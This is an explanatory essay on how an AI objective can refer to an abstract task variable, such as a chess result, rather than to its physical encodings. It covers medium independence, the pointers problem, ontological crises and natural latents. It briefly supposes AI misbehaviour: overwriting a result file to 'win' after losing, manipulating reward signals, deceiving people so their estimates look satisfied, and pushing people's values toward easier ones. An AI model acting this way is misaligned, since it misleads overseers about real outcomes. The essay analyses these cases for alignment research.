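# Pointing an objective at an abstraction rather than at its physical encodings

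## What a task variable is and how one value takes many physical forms

People who build AI systems often want a system to pursue something abstract, such as a high score, a strong position or a win. But a system can observe and change only physical things, such as pieces on a board, characters in a file or lit pixels on a screen. These can represent the abstract value but are not the value itself. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, ask whether an objective can refer to the abstract value itself, and whether that reference stays well defined once a system can create physical forms of the value that no designer foresaw. If a chess program's objective is really to make the word "win" appear on a screen, there are easier ways to do that than playing well. Philosophers have long argued about part of this problem, how one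 pattern can exist in many materials, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### One game and its carriers

Suppose an AI system plays White against a person on a wooden board, using a robot arm to move its pieces. A logging program follows the board through a camera and records each move and any resignation. When the game ends, the program works out White's result from this record and writes "win", "draw" or "loss" to a file. The file drives a screen in the hall, which shows the word, and a scoreboard on a web page, which shows 1, ½ or 0.

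A task variable is a quantity that people use to define a task. This game's task variables include the position and the result. The position changes with every move and includes everything that determines which moves are legal next, such as where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and which castling moves remain. The result has three possible values. An encoding is a physical state that carries a value of a task variable. If White wins, the stored bits of the file, the pixels in the hall, and the pixels of the scoreboard all encode the win. The record usually carries the result too, but a reader who knows the rules has to replay the moves to see who gave checkmate.

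A decoder *d* is a rule that maps a physical state *s* to the value *v* it carries, so that *d*(*s*) = *v*. The hall screen and the scoreboard need different decoders because one shows a word and the other a numeral. Many states map to the same value, and most things in the world, such as a cup of tea, map to none. An objective *u* about the task variable assigns a worth to *v*. But the system acts on *s*, so the worth of what it does is *u*(*d*(*s*)), which is defined only for states that *d* covers. Much of the disagreement in this area is about what *d* should give, if anything, for a state that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

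The carriers in the example also depend on one another. The displays depend on the file, the file depends on the record, and the record depends on the board. An onlooker who sees the two displays agree therefore learns something about the file, but doesn't gain two independent pieces of evidence about the game.

The AI system receives camera images and the contents of files, never the chess position or the result directly. It predicts its observations with a world model containing latent variables, which the system infers but never observes directly. Whether Black's king is in check could be one of them. The things and variables that a world model treats as existing make up its ontology. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes people in the same way, as receiving photon counts through their eyes and inferring trees, rocks and cars. Even an ideal reasoner could not work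 out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Wentworth adds that people care about the true values of such variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone who wants other people to be happy does not just want them to look happy. Similarly, an objective about the result of a chess game differs from an objective about the system's confidence that it has won, even though the system has only its estimates to act on.

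It is easy to confuse a task variable with a latent variable, which belongs to one particular model. The result of a chess game is a task variable because the rules of chess define it, whatever anyone's model contains. A system that has played thousands of games might have a latent variable that tracks the result, the word on the hall screen, or some mixture of the two. These possibilities would be very hard to tell apart as long as nobody interferes with the equipment.

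### Why any medium will do for chess

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland gave the standard account of why chess can take so many physical forms. Williams recounts in *Two senses of medium independence* that Haugeland imagined a game between two rooftop penthouses, with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and sixty-four rooftops as squares, which would still be chess. In football and billiards, by contrast, the size of the field or the texture of the table affects the play. Haugeland called the property that chess has and billiards lacks "medium independence", meaning that the same formal system can exist in any number of media with no difference that matters to the system.

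Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, defines a formal system by its pieces (he calls them "tokens"), its starting position, and the moves that are legal in any given position. The Open University's *Formal systems* applies the definition to chess, which has 32 pieces of six types. Such a system is self-contained, so the weather, the price of the set and the colour of the wood don't affect which moves are legal. It is also perfectly definite, because a piece is either on a square or not, barring mistakes and breakdowns. And a player can check the legality of any move in a finite number of steps. Haugeland calls a system with all three properties digital.

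Medium independence follows fairly directly. If the rules ignore everything about a pawn except that it is a pawn and where it stands, then anything can serve as a pawn, provided the players can put it in place and recognise it later. Haugeland notes that in a fancy set where each pawn is a different figurine, all of them are pawns because the rules give them the same moves. In a passage from his 1985 book, reproduced in *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, he says that a digital system needs reliable techniques for "producing and reidentifying" pieces from a set of types specified beforehand. He allows these techniques to be called "writing" and "reading", but warns that reading here means only telling pieces apart by type and position, not understanding them. A decoder is a reading technique in this sense. The condition that someone specifies the types beforehand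 is harmless in ordinary chess, but it may not be when one of the players can invent new physical carriers.

Two carriers of the same system need not look alike. Haugeland describes a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. Every domino starts in the start basket except D4, which is in the finish basket, and the player tries to reverse this arrangement by switching triads, which means moving each domino in the triad to the other basket. A triad is three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters. A switch is legal when the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket. This game is peg solitaire, though few people would guess it. Each domino stands for a slot on the board, and a domino in the start basket means that its slot holds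 a peg. Switching D2, D3 and D4 as the first move is the same as jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3 into the empty centre.

They are the same game because they are formally equivalent, which means that a translation between them meets three conditions. Each position in one system has a unique counterpart in the other; the starting positions correspond; and wherever play can lead from one position to another, it can lead between their counterparts. Haugeland concedes that this is a little stricter than necessary. The conditions apply to the whole system of positions and moves, so matching a single pair of positions doesn't establish equivalence. A translation can also fail just one condition. Suppose we swap the colours of all the pieces in chess, reflect the board so that rank 1 becomes rank 8, and give the move to the other side. Every legal move becomes a legal move, and every checkmate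 of White becomes a checkmate of Black, but the starting positions don't correspond because Black moves first in the translated game.

Chess is an example of what philosophers of mind call multiple realizability, in which many physically different kinds of state can realise the same higher-level kind. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used it against the theory that pain is a brain state. That theory requires a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some psychological state, if not pain then hunger, would have different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus. He dismissed the reply that the different states, joined with an "or", count as a single state. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics.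 People can make monetary exchanges with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive" and would leave out what makes them worth grouping together. Software is an everyday example, since no single physical process is common to all the hardware that can run "copy", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* points out.

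Some identifications of an abstract value with a physical state are compatible with the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports David Lewis's reply that such identities are relative to a domain, much as there is only one winning lottery number each week but it changes from week to week. An engineer can truthfully say that a win is a particular string of bits in this file on this machine, but that identity may not hold in other files or on other machines.

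Medium independence is also a stronger property than multiple realizability. Piccinini, in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, gives the example of mousetraps, which come in many designs but are not medium-independent because they have to catch mice, a specific concrete kind of thing. Football is partly medium-independent. Whether a shot was a goal depends on a ball, a line and two posts, but a score of 2–1 can be recorded on a chalkboard or in a database without losing anything. Many tasks given to AI systems probably resemble football more than chess in this respect, because they involve a concrete event and a record that could have been in almost any medium.

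None of this settles which physical things are carriers of a given game. That depends on when a physical system implements a particular formal description, which Williams calls the implementation question. The usual answers give a mapping between features of the description and features of the system, and a decoder is one such mapping. But mappings are easy to find. Putnam observed that one physical system can realise many different abstract machines at once, so he spoke of a system's states only relative to a chosen description of it.

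### A won position and this game

The chess example also needs the distinction between types and tokens. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, traces it to C. S. Peirce, who introduced it in 1906 by counting words. A printed page may contain "the" twenty times, although English has only one word "the". That word is a type, a pattern that can occur many times, and each patch of ink is a token, a single thing in a single place.

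The position on the wooden board after White's thirtieth move can be treated as a type or a token. The type can also turn up in other games, in a textbook diagram, or on a board where a child has put the pieces down at random. The token is its occurrence at this point in this game. Chess uses both ideas in the rule that a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. An arbiter has to judge whether positions are of the same type, then count only their occurrences within that game.

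Chess players call a position won for White if White has given checkmate or can force it whatever Black replies. "Reach a won position" is an objective about a type of position. Read literally, it is satisfied by any instance of that type, on any board, however the pieces got there. "Win this game" is an objective about one particular event. Even with only one board, White can achieve either objective without the other. White may reach a won position, blunder, and lose, or may win without ever having had a won position because the opponent resigns too early or runs out of time.

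Describing the position in more detail does not single out one particular game. Even a complete list of moves, from the opening to mate, is still a type, and anyone can play through it again on another board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* makes a parallel point about Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose". The abstract line has ten occurrences of words but no word tokens, because it contains no ink. Likewise, a list of moves contains positions but no boards. To single out this game, an objective needs something besides the list, such as a time and place, or a connection to these particular pieces.

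### Three questions that people run together

Someone who doubts that an AI system could aim at winning as such may have any of three doubts in mind.

One question is whether the abstraction exists. Philosophers dispute this for types in general. Peirce wrote that a type "does not exist", though Liebesman reads him as meaning only that types have no causal powers. For an objective, the more pressing worry is whether anything in the world corresponds to the variable. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Chess results seem much more likely than ghosts to correspond to something real, but that still needs an argument.

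Another doubt is whether an objective refers to the game's result, even if that result exists. If training rewards the system whenever a camera aimed at the hall screen picks up the word "win", the objective the system learns may be about pixels instead. Wentworth uses "the pointers problem" for the question of what would make a variable inside a model be about one thing in the world and not another. Some hold that this question has no answer outside the model.

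A definition that picks out the right thing now may still fail when new encodings appear. A designer could define a win by listing its current carriers, the file and the two displays, but the list would be incomplete once someone installed a third display. Fodor made the same point about money, arguing that a physical definition would have to cover "all the systems of monetary exchange that there could be", not just the existing ones. A designer can ordinarily postpone this problem by updating the list, but may not get the chance if the system creates its own carriers.

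Three test cases bear on these doubts. In each, the AI system has just lost the game at the wooden board. In the first, the forged record, it overwrites the file with "win", and both displays change to match. This is plainly tampering, which means changing the record or measurement of a task variable without changing what it was meant to record. In the second, the spare copy, it leaves the file alone and uses its arm to set up a won position on another board. In the third, the new code, it touches neither the pieces nor the file, but adopts a reading rule under which the lost position on the wooden board represents a won one.

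## The view that the term may have no meaning outside the model it came from

The most sceptical view is that words like "score" and "win" have meaning only inside somebody's model of the world. If so, the question of what "score" refers to in the physical world, or in a more capable system's model, may have no answer. The usual source for this view is Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth doesn't think this is true of every term, so the extreme version goes further than the essay, but the steps towards it are hard to reject.

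### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The reasoner picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables in the network are latent, and utility is mostly a function of these because they are the ones people care about.

The network can be far larger than the person could work through, because they fill in each part only when a question requires it. A short computer program can define an infinite list in the same way, computing only the entries that someone asks for. This is how a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. They also don't need to know their total utility to make a choice. If utility is a sum of terms *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + … and a decision affects only *X*₃, they only need to compare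 the values of *f*(*X*₃).

An AI system can easily pursue people's estimates of these variables instead of the true values they care about. Suppose it shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. The person would rank that world very low if they knew, but the pictures may not show it. If a few pictures do show mass graves, those pictures will probably come from news broadcasts, and the system may learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The obvious remedy is to have the system pursue what the person values and ignore how things look to them.

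But the person's utility function takes its inputs from the person's model, and those inputs may not correspond to anything outside the model. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts would not be satisfied with a false belief that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for this person. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The same problem affects the genocide example, where we can say that the system served the person's estimate at the expense of the truth only if there is a true value.

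If the AI system plans with the person's model, its plans will fail wherever that model is wrong, but if it plans with its own better model, the person's utility function may have no inputs. Asking the person to rank possible actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because they would judge the actions using their own model. That model may not include some actions at all, just as a premodern thinker's model would not have included genetic engineering.

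Wentworth lists several ways in which a latent variable in a person's model can fail to match the world. There may be no corresponding variable in the AI system's model or in physical reality. The person may never have estimated the variable. Their observations may be too few, or of the wrong kind, to determine its value. Their whole model may predict poorly. Only the first problem, which arises with ghosts and perpetual motion machines, may leave a question about the variable without an answer. With the others, an answer exists even if I never learn it, such as whether a friend who went missing ten years ago had a happy life.

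By contrast, Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. An alien with a radically different model could notice the pattern and realise that examining one tree gives information about others. So some latent variables seem to correspond to structures in the world. The pointers problem is to say which ones do, what each corresponds to, and what "correspond" means.

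### Several problems with one name

People use the name for other things too. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separated five problems in a follow-up essay in January 2021, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*:

- People can't examine a whole world, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate it better than they can. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values.
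- Designers can't write out everything that people value. They need a small amount of information that points a system towards human values and lets it learn the rest.
- Many utility functions fit the same behaviour, so a system can't identify someone's values just by watching what they do. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this.
- A system could have a precise account of what people value and still be unable to act on it, because the account refers to things that its own model doesn't contain. This is the ontology mismatch problem.
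- A system that is supposed to satisfy people's values, and is still uncertain what they are, may have an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth as writing mainly about ontology mismatch, and partly about the amplification problem. A chess result is a useful test case because it removes much of the other difficulty. The designer can write down that a win is worth 1 and a draw ½, without having to infer this from White's behaviour. The remaining question is what in the system's model counts as a win.

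Demski uses depression to show why a mismatch might arise even when both models are reasonable. Suppose five observed variables all correlate with one another. A modeller can link each of them to all the others, or add one hidden variable that accounts for the correlations. The hidden variable is worth adding if it makes the model shorter to describe or quicker to run without making it fit worse. These are reasons of convenience, but someone who believes in the hidden variable accepts an extra fact about the world, which could in principle vary separately from the five observed variables. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all of those phenomena in detail and have no variable for depression. It would be a mistake for this system to aim at convincing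 people that their depression had gone, and a waste for it to fall back on their cruder model.

One response is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, in which case a system should fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. He would say that a system tracks a latent variable if, according to the person's own beliefs, the system's estimates correlate robustly with the variable's true value. Correlation with the person's estimates would not be enough, since a system could achieve that through deception. This standard allows people to trust a system's judgement over their own, as a patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are, or a beginner at chess can believe a grandmaster who says that a position is won.

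Demski also revises the ghost example, since it is not obvious what has gone wrong if there are no ghosts and therefore no unhappy ghosts. A person who already knows how they would adjust doesn't pose much difficulty either, because the system could learn that as well. The hard case is a person whose reasons for honesty and family loyalty all involve the ghosts of their ancestors, and who would not trust their own first reaction to losing that belief. They might keep the same morals without the ghosts, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or keep some of it, and learning that there are no ghosts doesn't settle which they should do.

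### Carrying an objective into a new model

The mismatch can also occur within a single agent that replaces its own model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described this case nine years before Wentworth's essay. The agent starts with a model that its programmers understand, and they define its utility function over the states of that model. When the agent adopts a better model, the utility function assigns no value to any of the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent that had to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, would face one if its new physics contained no atoms.

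An agent could avoid such crises if its objective concerned only its own sensory inputs, which keep the same form whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *x* and the previous state, given by a matrix *T*ˣ. The agent then receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the current state, given by a matrix *A*. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model *O*₁ to the states of the old model *O*₀. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U*∘φ, which translates a new state into the old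 model and gives it the value it has there. Since φ can be probabilistic, the value of a new state may be a weighted average of several old values.

The choice of φ should depend on how the two models behave, and not on what anyone has named the states. De Blanc therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, we can translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. Writing *D* for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only when they are identical,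 the aim is to minimise

Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A search from random starting points found several local optima. The best map from ten runs sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and sent the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. Composing this map with the old utility function gave the right end a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0, which is what most people would expect.

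The goal in this example is easy to carry over because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the goal had been the square just to the left of it, the same φ would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. The middle square would get that value only because two old squares had looked alike, even though it was not part of the goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models and doesn't cover an agent whose sensors or motors change.

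### A score that splits into registers

A smaller example shows how the match can fail to be unique. Suppose an agent plays a game in which the score is either 0 or 1. Its two actions are *point*, which sets the score to 1, and *reset*, which sets it to 0. The old model has one state for each score, and the agent's utility equals the score. The agent then learns that the machine has two memory registers, A and B, rather than a single score, so the new model has four states. *Point* sets both registers to 1, and *reset* sets both to 0.

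Suppose first that the agent can't see a screen and gets the same blank observation in every state. De Blanc's criterion then requires the state with two 0s to map to score 0, and the state with two 1s to map to score 1. But it places no condition on the two states in which the registers disagree. Both actions overwrite both registers, so it makes no difference to any prediction how φ translates those states. Every choice gives a total divergence of exactly zero. Three of these equally good maps lead to the following utilities:

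| Register A | Register B | φ reads A | φ reads B | φ takes the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences don't matter as long as *point* and *reset* are the only actions. If the agent later gains a way to write to B alone, setting B to 1 from a score of 0 is worth 0 under the first map, 1 under the second and ½ under the third. Nothing in the old model or its dynamics shows which is right.

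If the agent also has a screen that shows the contents of B, the observation terms raise the divergence of some maps, because the old model predicts that the screen shows the score. The map that reads B still has a divergence of zero. The averaging map gains one bit of divergence for each of the two mixed states, and the map that reads A has an infinite divergence because it rules out things that the screen would show. The match is now unique, but it may be the wrong one. If the people who made the game regard A as the score and B as a copy for the display, the method has selected the display copy. De Blanc rejected objectives about sensory inputs because an agent might manipulate them, and in this example the observation terms reintroduce some of that problem.

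In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy noted that its problem is similar to de Blanc's and suggested a different arrangement. The agent starts with a loose model that never changes, and its rewards are defined over the states of that model. Each detailed hypothesis it considers comes with its own map back to the loose model, so the objective doesn't need translating after a discovery. In the register example, "the score is A" and "the score is B" would be two separate hypotheses, and the agent could be uncertain between them. This is neater than repairing the objective afterward, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. Kosoy lists as an open question what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when observation can't distinguish between its hypotheses.

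### Diamonds and rabbits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described a version of the problem that doesn't depend on vague human values. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* asks for a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given a vast amount of computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, which is about as precise as a physical goal can be. But Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that the designer may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents them. Suppose the designer avoids the question of representation by allowing only models in which the universe consists of classical atoms, with carbon clearly labelled. When the agent sees evidence of quantum mechanics, it can't conclude that quantum mechanics is true. The simplest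 explanation available to it is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours. A commenter under the article objects that the problem arises only because of the toy example, since nobody expects to build a real system by writing down a model of the world and saying what diamond is within it. That criticism of the example seems fair, though the same commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

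The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued for a more radical conclusion about human language. In the story retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits everything that the speaker says and does, but so does "undetached rabbit part", since one is never present without the other. Quine claimed that even with all the evidence, there would be no fact about which of them the word refers to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains, he thought that any real difference requires a physical difference. Philosophers do not universally accept his arguments, as *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (2020) notes. The two registers resemble the rabbit and its parts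 as long as they always agree. But nobody can produce a rabbit without rabbit parts, whereas an engineer can set B to 1, leave A at 0, and see what the agent does. If the agent already had a settled disposition for that situation, a physical fact separated the two readings all along. Otherwise, Quine's conclusion looks right about that agent.

### Whether a score is like a ghost

A system that modelled a machine's voltages and memory cells could predict everything the scoreboard will show without having a variable for the score. On the sceptical view, an objective about the score would have nothing to refer to in that system's model, just as an objective about the happiness of ghosts would have nothing to refer to in ours. A designer who insisted that the system pursue the real score would, on this view, be making Wentworth's type error.

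The comparison with ghosts is weak, however. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts has made a factual mistake, but people created scores by writing rules for when White gets a 1, and no discovery about electronics could show that nobody has ever won a game of chess. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that several problems go under this one name. One arises when the object of a goal doesn't exist, as when someone sets out to find a sister they don't have. Another is multiple realizability, when one thing in the old model turns out to have many forms in the new one. A score seems to present only the second problem.

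A model can contain the score without having a separate "score" variable. If it contains A and B, and both are 1, anyone who knows how the game works can calculate that the score is 1, but no amount of detail about the physical world would let them calculate the happiness of ghosts. Whether a model has a separate variable for something depends partly on how it organises its information, as in Demski's example of depression.

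Another proposal, from Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default go on valuing it under its new description. A person who valued warmth would have no reason to stop on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. But the rule is harder to apply if they had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth, because their old attitude would then cover two different physical kinds. Similarly, the rule is easy to apply to the registers only when they agree. In a related Arbital example, the diamond maximizer discovers neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Learning more physics will not settle this, because the answer depends partly on what the agent values about diamonds.

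Stipulation also has limits. The rules of chess define a win in terms of pieces, squares and players, and these words come from human models too. The definition of diamond was just as explicit, but it still depended on what "carbon atom" means. A designer who defines a win as checkmate on this board still has to say which lumps of matter are the board and the pieces, and what counts as a resignation. Chess has one advantage over diamonds, which is that it is medium-independent. A change from classical to quantum physics leaves the legal moves and the rules for working out a result from a position unchanged, so only the decoder needs translating.

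The sceptical view seems wrong about ordinary scores, because every reasonable translation gives them the same value. It is much more plausible for states in which the candidate translations disagree and nobody has stipulated an answer. An AI system that can make its own encodings may produce many such states. Wentworth, who stated the problem, has also worked on an answer. He starts from the tree and looks for conditions under which agents with different models would have to share a latent variable, which he calls a natural latent.

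## The view that patterns in the world fix the abstraction

Anyone who studies a gas for long enough ends up with a variable for its temperature, or at least with variables from which they could calculate it. If most concepts were like temperature, their meaning would not depend on which model an agent had. Wentworth thinks many concepts are like this. He calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis and divides it into three claims in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. The first is that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions if the minds were selected by evolution, training or something similar. The second is that people already use most of these abstractions. The third is that the abstractions mostly consist of the small part of the information about a thing that still matters far away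 from it.

If the hypothesis holds for games, a designer could refer to a win without first finding out how an AI system's model represents one.

### Why different minds might share abstractions

Wentworth's best evidence comes from how children learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at an apple can soon pick out other apples. If a picture is a string of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for which of them show an apple. A learner that treated all these rules alike would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, so the baby must already have a short list of things the word might mean. According to the hypothesis, that list comes from patterns in the world, such as apples, that the baby noticed before hearing the words for them.

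This is good evidence that a short list exists, but not that every kind of mind has the same one. Evolution may have built the list into human babies, in which case a system with a different history could have a different list. The apparent convergence between separately trained neural networks, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) also cites, is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence from babies.

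A mathematical argument also supports this view. In our universe, things directly affect only what is near them, so events on a chessboard can affect distant events only through whatever surrounds the board. We can divide those surroundings into nested shells, and noise destroys some information at every shell. In the limit, only information that the shells conserve almost perfectly still matters far away, a result Wentworth calls the telephone theorem. The exact angle of a knight on its square affects the light and air nearby, but information about it is soon lost. The moves may reach a newspaper on another continent, because at each step someone reads the type and square of each piece and writes them out again. The result of the game will usually travel further than the moves.

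Information need not spread equally in all directions. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagines a house with an antenna that beams out *The Simpsons*. Wentworth replies that the episode is an abstraction belonging to the cone of air that carries the signal. The air on the other side of the house contains none of it. Similarly, the result of a chess game belongs to the particular files, screens and memories that it has reached.

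Wentworth doesn't think good performance alone makes minds share abstractions. An optimal system could encrypt its inputs, work on data that looks like noise, and decrypt the results. He expects convergence mainly among systems that still perform well when their parameters or data change slightly. The hypothesis is therefore partly a prediction about what selection tends to produce, so no theorem about ideal agents could establish it. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proved a narrower result, which gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

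### Two agents who agree on what they see

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model that predicts the same two observable variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, but their models may explain the observations with completely different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses.

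They require each agent's latent to explain everything that connects the two observables. This is mediation, which means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know the latent:

P[*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ] = P[*X*₁ | Λ] · P[*X*₂ | Λ].

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls. Early rolls help us predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias.

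Redundancy means that each observable alone determines the latent, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For example, we can tell a bicycle's colour from any one of several small patches of a photograph. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

The main theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediating latent to a pipe between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Anything we can learn from either end must have come through the pipe, so we could also learn it by looking inside.

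The proof is short when there are two observables and no approximation. Suppose Λᴬ satisfies redundancy, Λᴮ satisfies mediation, and Λᴮ has the value λ. If Λᴬ could still be either "win" or "loss", then *f*₁(*X*₁) could be "win" and *f*₂(*X*₂) could be "loss". Since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given λ, there would be some chance of both. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always agree, and this must also hold in Bob's model because he and Alice make the same predictions about the observables. So Λᴬ can have only one value when Λᴮ is λ, which means Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ.

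If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows *X*₁, being told *X*₁ again can't help him predict *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. This result is called the translatability theorem, and it means that two agents who both have natural latents over the same observables can translate in either direction.

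If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the results. The error in mediation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the error in redundancy is the entropy of the latent given one observable (the average uncertainty that remains, in bits). With two observables, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

The assumptions are fairly demanding. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into *X*₁ and *X*₂. One reader who reviewed the 2023 post pointed out that it isn't clear how to pick these variables out of a general stream of data.

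### Temperature and coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's favourite example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy very nearly holds. The motion of the molecules is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the other. That is mediation. Other candidates show how a latent can contain too little information or too much:

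| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes, nearly | Yes, nearly |
| Whether the gas is above 50°C | No | Yes, nearly |
| Exact state of the first chunk | Yes | No |
| Temperature and an unrelated die roll | Yes, nearly | No |

If we know only that the gas is above 50°C, the two chunks are still correlated, because if one is at 80°C the other will be too. The first chunk's exact state includes a great deal that nobody could work out from the second.

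Suppose Bob has no variable for temperature but tracks every molecule in the gas between the two chunks. His latent still mediates between the chunks, so by the theorem, the temperature estimated from them is very nearly a function of what he tracks, even if he has never thought of calculating it.

The paper's coin example quantifies the error. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median.

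The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or roughly 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the range, and for those the first median has about one bit of uncertainty. So the average uncertainty about the first median, given the second batch, should be about 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. The error in mediation is zero, so by the theorem the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof reduces this to 0.058 bits.

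The median is not itself a natural latent because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If Carol gets 900 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 900 in the second, and "mostly heads" leaves that out. With only one flip in each batch, no natural latent exists even approximately. The two flips match two thirds of the time, so they are related, but neither comes close to determining the bias. Demski's example of depression may fail for the same reason, since no single symptom determines how depressed someone is. Grouping the observations can help. Wentworth and Lorell get much better error bounds for 1,000 die rolls by treating them as two batches of 500.

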